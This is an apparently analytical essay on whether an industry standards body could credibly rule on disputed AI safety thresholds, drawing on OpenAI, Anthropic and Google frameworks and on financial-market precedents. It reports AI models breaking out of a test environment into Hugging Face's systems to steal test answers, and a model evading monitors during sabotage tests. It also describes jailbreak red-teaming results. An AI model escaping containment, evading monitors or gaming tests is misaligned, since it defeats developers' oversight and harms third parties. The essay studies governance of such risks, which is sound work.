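# Industry bodies as judges of disputed AI safety thresholds

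## The rulings at issue, who makes them now, and when a ruling deserves belief

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Laws and proposals define the group differently. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) would for now include anyone who maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a threshold that only a handful of models on the market meet. Thomas wants a capability test to replace this threshold eventually, because the amount of computing used to train a model is at best a rough guide to what it can do. Anthropic has suggested financial criteria for the firm as a whole.

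Some of these companies have adopted policies that tie their own conduct to what their models can do. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Under such a policy, the company sets a level of dangerous capability in advance, called a *threshold*. It tests new models against the threshold and promises to add safeguards or hold a model back once the model reaches it. A *determination* is a formal finding that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or that the safeguards are sufficient. It becomes a *contested determination* when an informed party disputes it with evidence or argument.

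At present, each company rules on its own models. The idea of an industry body doing so became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that nobody had yet set out the body's enforcement powers.

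### Thresholds and the tests behind them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research). In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical when it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or when it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal. One form of Critical self-improvement is a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several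 months.

The harms OpenAI has in mind here would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document that explains how the company meets Californian and European law, uses the same wording for the top cyber level, but its definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. An outsider who disputes a ruling on that level needs to know which scale of harm OpenAI is using.

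The consequences of crossing a threshold depend on its level. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to protect it with stronger security during development. A Critical model must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If OpenAI has not yet worked out what those safeguards would be, the framework calls for a halt to further development. However, if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

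These thresholds are all written descriptions, and testers cannot directly measure whether a model meets them. They will not have novices try to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, so they measure proxies. For biological weapons, OpenAI asks the model questions about five stages of the work, from the first idea to the release of the weapon, including how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. To try to get as much from the model as a determined misuser could, the testers use the strongest settings, a variant that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). OpenAI still treats each result as a lower bound, because someone may find a better technique after the model is released.

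OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each one, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have crossed the actual threshold. Slower work can follow: attacks by human experts, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside groups. A low score can help to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but OpenAI concedes that a high score does not establish that it has. The company decides by "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

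The case of Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much judgment can be involved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the company's evidence. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI assembled a fresh set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, through which it ran commands on the host machine, and on a hardened operating system, where it went from an ordinary account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which may well be right. But one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical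 systems, and people at OpenAI had to decide that they were enough evidence.

### From test result to decision

The people who run the tests come first in the chain. At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did this work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, but OpenAI denies it. In both accounts, as described in Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for separate subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety.

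The testers put their results in a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report on the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group then judges whether the protections are sufficient. These are separate rulings, so a company can be strict about the model and lenient about the safeguards, or the reverse.

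The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk, and can decide without the group's participation. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision on what the group recommends. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership and can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

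OpenAI decides whether to seek outside opinion. The advisory group "may opt" to hear independent experts, and the company brings in third-party testers if it judges that a release warrants them and suitable ones are available. An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can raise a concern, which the company commits to investigating. The framework has no equivalent process for an informed outsider who thinks a determination is wrong.

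Astra went through the whole sequence in under four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. This followed its practice, described in its later framework, of treating a model as over the threshold when it cannot show that the model is under it. By 18 August, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, partly because other OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing as the activity it watched. On 1 September, OpenAI ruled in a single post that Astra had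 crossed the threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, with its *Safety overview* (2026).

Anthropic's procedure has been similar. Under an earlier version of its policy, quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff would write a report making an affirmative case that a model was far enough below the threshold, then send it to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and since April a trust attached to the company has been able to request outside review of its risk reports.

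Shortly before the rewrite, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) ruled the other way on one of its own models, determining that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold. That threshold was roughly the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and crossing it would have required the company to set out the risks of the model pursuing its own goals and how it had reduced them. The company added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, so that not everything would rest on that judgment. The company's candour about these limits is directly relevant to how much weight an outsider should give the ruling.

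### Self-regulatory organizations

The alternative the industry is considering is a *self-regulatory organization* (SRO), a private body, usually funded by its members, that writes and enforces rules for an industry. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which governs American brokerage firms. Thomas (2026) describes how FINRA works in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Every brokerage firm must join to trade securities, and more than 3,000 have. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget. FINRA examines and investigates its members, and it can fine, suspend or permanently bar a firm.

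FINRA is a private body, and its rules start with the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, approves or rejects those rules and hears appeals from FINRA's decisions. A firm can then go to federal court. An agency with the SEC's role is a *supervisor*, and an SRO whose rules and rulings it can review, change or overturn is a *supervised SRO*.

Firms join and leave a trade association as they please, and it has no power to punish them. When Thomas wrote in April 2026, every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum coordinates work on risk among its members but has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. An outside auditor, often a paid contractor, examines a particular company against a standard that someone else may have written. It reports what it finds, and others decide whether to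 act. A self-regulatory organization writes the standard, checks compliance and imposes the penalty. The body that the three developers reportedly plan would have no supervisor, and FINRA's legal force depends on having one.

The analogy with finance is looser than it first appears, because an AI SRO would have far fewer members and would face a different kind of question. Thomas expects perhaps a dozen members, so almost any ruling would concern a company that pays a noticeable share of the budget. He thinks the small number also makes oversight easier, and a dozen firms are indeed simpler to watch than thousands. To show how the body would work, he imagines a developer whose model scores above a set mark on a biological-risk test and must then pass further tests before release. If the developer releases the model anyway, the SRO suspends it and imposes a fine. In this example the score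 settles whether the model has crossed the threshold. Under developers' actual policies, a score is only a sign, and the hard part is the judgment that follows. Thomas notes in his later article that the 2026 proposals do not describe what happens when a developer contests a determination.

### What a ruling should do to an outsider's belief

A *credible ruling* is one that should change the belief of an outsider who does not already trust the body that made it. The size of that change should depend on how much more likely the body is to issue the ruling if it is true than if it is false. If a panel clears every model regardless of the evidence, its rulings give the outsider no reason to change their belief.

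To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A careful panel rules "not crossed" for 10% of models that have crossed and 90% of models that have not. A lenient panel, reluctant to burden the companies that fund it, gives that ruling for 60% of models that have crossed and 95% of models that have not. The table applies these rates to 1,000 such models, of which 200 have crossed the threshold and 800 have not.

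| | Careful panel | Lenient panel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ruled "not crossed", and had not crossed | 720 | 760 |
| Ruled "not crossed", but had crossed | 20 | 120 |
| **Chance of a crossing after "not crossed"** | **2.7%** | **13.6%** |
| Ruled "crossed", and had crossed | 180 | 80 |
| Ruled "crossed", but had not crossed | 80 | 40 |
| **Chance of a crossing after "crossed"** | **69%** | **67%** |

The careful panel clears 740 models, of which 20 (2.7%) are over the line. The lenient panel clears 880, of which 120 (13.6%) are over the line. An outsider who began by giving a model a 20% chance of being over the line learns a good deal from a clearance by the careful panel but little from one by the lenient panel. A ruling of "crossed" should raise that chance to nearly the same level whichever panel makes it, 69% for the careful panel and 67% for the lenient one. This is because a panel that dislikes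 ruling against the industry does so mainly when the evidence leaves it little choice. This kind of bias therefore mostly devalues rulings that favour the industry, which are the ones a sceptical public most needs to be able to trust.

The lesson depends on the direction of the bias. Members of an industry body are also competitors, and a finding of "crossed" that holds up one company's product may suit the rest. Thomas lists the wish to see rivals scrutinised as one reason an SRO would enforce its rules at all. If rivals packed a panel so that it ruled "crossed" in 95% of true crossings but also in 40% of non-crossings, a model ruled "crossed" would have only a 37% chance of being over the threshold. An outsider has to ask who gains from a particular ruling, because it will not always be the industry as a whole.

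Leniency does more harm in disputed cases. A determination usually becomes contested because somebody competent has given a reason to doubt it, so the starting chance of a crossing is likely to be above 20%. If it is 50%, a ruling of "not crossed" leaves a 10% chance of a crossing when the panel is careful and 39% when it is lenient. Outsiders generally don't know which kind of panel they are dealing with. If the two seem equally likely, then even with the original 20%, a ruling of "not crossed" leaves an 8.6% chance, about three times what it would be if they knew the panel was careful. A panel therefore needs both to be careful and to give outsiders a way to confirm that it is.

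By this reasoning, the company rulings of 2026 deserve different degrees of belief. OpenAI's finding that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold brought delay, expense and restrictions on the company's own product, so even someone who distrusts OpenAI has reason to take it seriously. It still deserves some discount, because a reputation for very powerful models can also attract customers. The same people found that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, which allowed a release two days later. That finding needs much more support from outside the company before it should sway a sceptic much. Anthropic's ruling of "not crossed" for Claude Opus 4.6 also favoured the company, and Anthropic's remarks about subjectivity are a reason to suppose that the miss rate, the share of true crossings that such a process clears, is not small. None of this suggests that either company got the answer wrong.

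The careful panel's rulings are credible, but it still clears 20 models that it should have stopped. In the same example, a panel that never opened the file and always ruled "not crossed" would be right 80% of the time, yet even its correct rulings would deserve no belief. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a ruling deserves belief. The careful panel is right in 90% of cases and the lenient one in 84%, but a clearance from the lenient panel leaves five times as much risk.

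Whether developers accept a panel's rulings is a separate question from whether the rulings deserve belief. Developers may accept rulings because they find them convincing or because the rulings seldom burden them, and a lenient panel could easily be more popular with its members than a stricter one. Legal force is also separate from credibility. A FINRA suspension binds a broker who thinks it mistaken, subject to appeal, and would do so even if nobody outside the industry believed the finding behind it. A ruling of no crossing from a panel without legal power could still lower a sceptic's estimate of the probability of a crossing from 20% to 2.7%, if the sceptic had good grounds for thinking that the panel missed only one crossing in ten.

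## Working out what a dispute is about: threshold cases at AI companies

The imaginary panels above only had to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. In the disputes of 2025 and 2026, people who seemed to be arguing about that were often arguing about something else. Some disagreed over what the tests showed or what the threshold's words meant. Others doubted that the safeguards were good enough, or objected that the company had changed the threshold. A panel of security researchers might miss very few crossings when the dispute is over what a test shows, but have no special skill at interpreting a disputed clause. Any body that takes on these cases therefore has to work out what a dispute is about before choosing who should decide it.

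### What the tests show

A company can sometimes avoid this question by acting as though the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the third level, ASL-3, aimed to make models harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. It had not determined that the model needed this level, but it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was under the threshold.

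Nobody had to settle the question before that release. A dispute would be more likely if Anthropic wanted to remove the safeguards, because it would need a ruling that the threshold had not been crossed, which favours the company.

The February 2026 ruling that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold was of that kind. The model's system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model), as quoted in *The Memo* (2026), reported that Opus 4.6 had "saturated" most of Anthropic's automated tests, scoring so high that they could no longer help rule out that it had crossed the threshold. Estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

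METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives details of the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher outright. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

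METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and months of public use, and it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. The survey's lowest answer covered too wide a range, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result as 16 who put it at 1%. A technical panel could improve the measurement by offering finer answers, surveying more people, or giving the model a researcher's actual work. But if some of the staff had a different threshold in mind, part of the problem was the threshold's wording, which better measurement would not have fixed.

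Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its testers run what Google DeepMind calls "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold that signals when a model is getting close to one of these levels. A model can reach the alert threshold without reaching the level, so anyone who disputes a Google result has to specify which one they mean. The final decision stays inside the company. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses company policies, a corporate governance body must approve a structured argument that Google has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level before Google makes such a model generally available.

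### What the words mean

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework linked that rating to safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving staff or sabotaging research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that this could also be illegal, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety policies.

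OpenAI did not claim to have the disputed safeguards. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had described the framework's wording as ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy, citing proxy tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release, and that in any case it could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy.

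One of the two disputes here is whether long-range autonomy is a second condition. That is a question of interpretation, which a panel of lawyers could answer from the text, its earlier versions and OpenAI's past statements, without running tests. Their answer might well have decided the case, because OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which was not in real time, would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on these risks.

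The model's actual autonomy matters only if OpenAI's reading is right. OpenAI applied a different standard to autonomy than to cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it, while admitting that it had no robust test. Some evidence in the same document suggested that the model did have such autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen it still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. If OpenAI had also asked whether it could rule out long-range autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

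California's attorney general could enforce the law, but a representative would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, was still pressing the point in July, when a larger dispute began. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a security test. Calvin and Johnston both thought the models appeared to have reached the Critical threshold (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*). OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this and promised a review.

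The two sides largely agreed about what the models had done, and the main question was whether it met the wording of the Critical threshold. Johnston conceded that this was open to doubt, because the threshold calls for exploits "of all severity levels" and the attack might not have included the most serious kind, such as those that give control of an operating system's core. But a model can also reach Critical by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, with no stated requirement about severity. A panel would have to decide whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel, and security experts could help with both. It would also have to decide whether instructions to solve a security test count as a high-level goal, which is closer to a question for a lawyer.

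OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company had not intended to release. The lack of release plans would not exempt the prototype from the Critical rules, which apply during development. But OpenAI had evidently not rated it Critical, because on 1 September the company called Astra the first model it was designating Critical.

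### Whether the safeguards suffice

OpenAI did put safeguards in place to stop outsiders from using GPT-5.3-Codex for cyberattacks. Expert testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a whole range of requests, and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another with only about ten hours of manual work. That jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of requests that OpenAI had supplied, with up to 200 attempts at each. OpenAI's advisory group still found the safeguards sufficient. The company reasoned that universal jailbreaks are hard to discover, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could quickly fix any that came to light.

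One can accept all these figures and still doubt the conclusion. Testers can measure how long a safeguard takes to break, but deciding how long it should take means deciding how much risk other people should bear, and the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" gives no figure. A technical panel could at least narrow the disagreement. For example, it could check OpenAI's claim about monitoring by counting how many of the successful testers the company would have caught, and how soon.

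OpenAI had better, though still mixed, evidence for Astra's safeguards. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one in twelve for Astra's other defences to catch. OpenAI also set traps modelled on the Hugging Face attack. Sol, without its usual safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI reported on the day of release that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The company had already restarted a large training run, which it had put on hold, on 28 August, four days before it announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

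OpenAI is being sued over the safeguards it used during testing. In August 2026, state officials told the company in a *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that it might have violated state and federal law. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that "every major AI lab" faced it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

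That reply is a reason to worry about industry panels, because their members would be inclined to compare a company's safeguards with their own. If every laboratory has the same weakness, the comparison makes it look acceptable. A court need not treat common practice as good enough. However, California brought its case under unfair-competition and nuisance law, so the court could rule against OpenAI without deciding whether any model was High or Critical. It may never answer the question that Calvin and Johnston raised in July.

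### Whether the company may change the threshold

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. It had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that the new version allowed OpenAI to release a High model once it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the dangers. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework, leaving it to usage rules and other policies, and made long-range autonomy a "research category", which it would study without High and Critical thresholds. OpenAI said areas in this category could pose severe risks but did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, and that it was still developing tests for them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that OpenAI needed to track it at the top level.

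Ten months later, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on long-range autonomy, for which the company had no threshold and no good test. Another critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). If OpenAI read that trigger narrowly, nothing else in the framework would trigger those safeguards.

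The note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card falls somewhere between interpreting a rule and changing it. OpenAI promised to make the rule's intended meaning more explicit in future versions. If the critics had read the existing text correctly, that clarification was an amendment, which OpenAI had applied to a model before adopting it.

On 18 August 2026, eleven days after it said that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced that it would change the framework again, to cover safeguards across training and deployment and to reflect what future models could do. Most of the document dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so there was good reason to update it. But a company with a model at the threshold has an interest in where the threshold is set next. OpenAI did, however, rule on Astra under the wording it had already published. Anthropic's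 February rewrite also came after its ruling on Opus 4.6.

Revisions can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels, which start a process of assessment and mitigation before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It is harder to tell whether the September 2025 revision made the framework stricter. Google DeepMind (2025) said it "sharpened" the definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. A sharper definition is easier to apply, but it may leave out models that a vaguer one would have covered. A technical panel could check this by applying the old and new definitions to the same past models.

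Finding anyone with the authority to refuse a change would be harder. Johnston describes SB 53 as letting a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, so long as it does not break the plan or lie about it. A company could therefore lower its standards shortly before a model would have failed them and still comply with the law.

### Choosing a judge for each dispute

A technical panel would include people who can test models and safeguards, while a legal panel would include people used to interpreting rules and commitments. A public body would have legal powers and some claim to act for people outside the industry. Each could contribute to all four kinds of dispute.

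| Dispute | Technical panel | Legal panel | Public body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tests show | Repeat the tests or design better ones | Decide which side has to prove its case | Demand unpublished results |
| What the words mean | Explain terms such as "hardened" | Interpret the text and its history | Make one reading binding |
| Whether the safeguards suffice | Measure how hard they are to break | Check them against the company's promises | Decide how much risk the public should bear |
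| Whether the company may change the threshold | Find which models the change would affect | Decide which version applies to a model | Refuse the change, if the law allows |

The order in which lawyers and technical experts work can matter as much as the choice between them. If an industry body had sent the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex straight to a technical panel, the experts could have spent weeks devising a test for long-range autonomy before learning that the framework did not make such autonomy a condition. It would have been better for the lawyers to go first. If they had rejected OpenAI's reading of the framework, there would have been little left to test, because the company had already described its own monitoring. If they had accepted it, they could have decided who had to prove what about the model's autonomy and then handed the case to the technical panel.

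Public bodies have the strongest powers, but they can be slow. California sued about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, while Astra went from a possible Critical rating to release in 27 days. Even subpoenas may not produce the facts quickly. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered them with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. An industry panel with engineers on call and access by contract could well be faster, which would help when the dispute is about test results and a release is days away.

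Whoever decides what a dispute is about has some control over how it ends. OpenAI presented the GPT-5.3-Codex case as a problem of ambiguous drafting, while the Midas Project presented it as a broken commitment. A company that refers its own cases to a panel could ask a narrow technical question and receive an honest answer that doesn't address the complaint. The complainant should therefore help frame the questions, and the panel should answer each one separately. If a panel ruled only that the Hugging Face prototype was "not Critical", outsiders could not tell whether it thought the flaws were too minor, the target too poorly defended or the attack too ordinary.

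## Writing the rule before the dispute: cancelled trades on exchanges

People argue less over how to resolve a dispute if they agreed on the rule before anyone knew whom it would hurt. Exchanges learn this when prices go badly wrong and they must decide which trades to cancel. If someone has sold a $30 share for a penny, cancelling the sale spares the seller the loss and takes a windfall from the buyer.

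### The 60% line

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 20 minutes. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, reported in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the Dow Jones index lost 5.5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of it in a minute and a half. Some shares fell much further, including those of the consulting firm Accenture, for which bids dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds because the only bids left were placeholders that dealers had never expected anyone to accept.

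As the markets closed, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by the staffs of the American futures and securities regulators, counted 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 securities. Of these securities, 227 were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like ordinary shares. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices.

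According to the same report, 1,148 trades in exchange-traded funds were left standing because their prices were 50% to 60% below the 2:40 level, just short of the line. The sellers received $7.7 million for holdings that had been worth between $15 million and $19 million a few minutes earlier.

The exchanges already had thresholds for these cases. Under rules that the SEC (2009) had announced the year before, an exchange could consider cancelling a trade only if its price differed from the last price by more than a set percentage: 10% for shares under $25, 5% for those between $25 and $50, and 3% for those above $50. For an event involving five or more securities, the threshold was 10%. These were minimums, so an exchange could choose a higher percentage and let trades below it stand. Someone who sold at half price that afternoon therefore could not have worked out from the rules whether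 the sale would be cancelled.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) found that the process for cancelling trades had not been clear enough to traders, and cited reports that it had added to the confusion. BATS, one of the exchanges, said the cancellations were announced late because the exchanges needed time to agree on a percentage. Uncertainty about cancellations may also have affected trading during the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported that firms whose automated systems had shut down considered the risk of cancelled trades, among other factors, when deciding what to do next.

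In September 2010, the SEC approved new rules that kept the bands and removed most of the discretion. By then the exchanges had begun to pause trading for five minutes in any large stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A few trades could still occur before a pause took effect everywhere, and the new rules covered those as well as larger events.

| Event | Distance from the reference price at which exchanges cancel trades |
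|---|---:|
| Pause in a stock priced at $25 or less | 10% |
| Pause in a stock priced above $25 and up to $50 | 5% |
| Pause in a stock priced above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 stocks, no pause | 10% |
| 20 or more stocks, no pause | 30% |

With a 30% line instead of 60%, exchanges would have cancelled roughly 4,300 more of the 6 May trades in exchange-traded funds alone. Nothing in the record shows that 30% is better than 60%. The benefit, Schapiro said when the SEC (2010) announced the proposals, was "certainty in advance as to which trades will be broken". Anyone with the price record could also check whether an exchange had followed its rule.

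The exchanges kept some discretion in the largest events, where they could still choose the moment from which to take the reference price. The asset manager BlackRock objected that this might leave the process arbitrary. BATS replied that the last sale would sometimes be the wrong starting point, for example when the disruption had already distorted it.

### Nickel on the London Metal Exchange

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had a much looser rule, which let it cancel any trade "where the Exchange considers it appropriate". The LME is a for-profit company that writes and enforces the rules of its own market and is supervised by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), so it works much like a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO).

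On 7 March 2022, the price of nickel for delivery in three months on the London Metal Exchange rose from just under $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. Trading reopened at 1 a.m. on 8 March. The price reached $60,000 by 4:49 and $101,365 by 6:08, then fell back to about $80,000. The exchange suspended the market at 8:15, and at 12:05 it announced it was cancelling every nickel trade made since midnight. *R Elliott Associates LP Ors. v. The London Metal Exchange Anor* (Swift and Bright, 2023), the High Court's judgment on the case, puts the value of those trades at about $12 billion.

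The LME cancelled the morning's trades because of margin, the money that members must deposit with its clearing house, LME Clear, in case they default. LME Clear guarantees every contract on the exchange and bases margin on the latest prices. If the trades had stood, LME Clear would have had to demand about $19.75 billion at short notice, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Elliott Associates LP & Anor v The London Metal Exchange & Anor* (Males, 2024). Managers feared that several members would fail.

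The cancellation helped anyone who had bought nickel at those prices and spared members with large short positions (bets on a falling price) from the margin demand, but it hurt sellers. Elliott, a group of investment funds, had options to buy nickel at $23,000 to $27,000 a tonne and was selling as the price spiked. It put its lost profit at $456 million, and Jane Street, a trading firm, put its own at about $15 million. LME Clear also gained from the cancellation, because it would have had to take over the positions of any member that defaulted. It has the same owner as the LME, so the exchange was ruling on a matter in which its own corporate group had a lot at stake.

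Elliott and Jane Street sued the LME. Elliott argued that the LME had no power to cancel the trades and should first have heard from those who would lose money. It also complained that the exchange's chief executive had not investigated the cause of the spike or worked out when the market had become disorderly. The High Court dismissed both claims in November 2023. Jane Street did not appeal, and Elliott lost in the Court of Appeal in October 2024.

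The law required the LME to have a power to cancel trades after an extreme price move, as the appeal judges noted in a passage quoted in City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed*. Traders had accepted that power by contract when they used the market. The High Court also stressed that judges give latitude to specialist bodies such as exchanges, according to Mondaq's *Administrative Court emphasises contractual context in dismissing judicial review challenge*. The Court of Appeal accepted that Elliott's agreements were a form of property. But they were subject to the LME's power to cancel them from the start, as Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide* explains, so using that power did not infringe Elliott's rights.

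### Why the regulator fined an exchange that had won in court

In March 2025, the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million. The FCA's press office called this the first enforcement action against a British exchange of this kind. The fine concerned the LME's controls, not the cancellation. It covers a period ending at 8:15 a.m. on 8 March 2022, nearly four hours before the LME announced that it was cancelling the trades.

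The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) describes how the LME had numeric limits but let junior staff turn them off. Its trading system rejected orders outside certain price bands. The widest, the static band, had never restrained trading in any metal until 7 March, when staff responded by widening it from $2,350 to $6,000. At 4:49 the next morning, the overnight team in Hong Kong, usually two people, suspended the bands. The price rose from $60,000 to over $101,000 in the next 80 minutes.

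The team believed its main job was to let genuine trades through. No written policy covered when staff could suspend the bands or whose permission they needed. The managers deciding whether the market had become disorderly did not know the bands were off. The LME had never told the market that the static band existed and had hardly mentioned it in its own manuals. When outside reviewers criticised its controls in 2021, the LME said this was because the reviewers had not known about the band.

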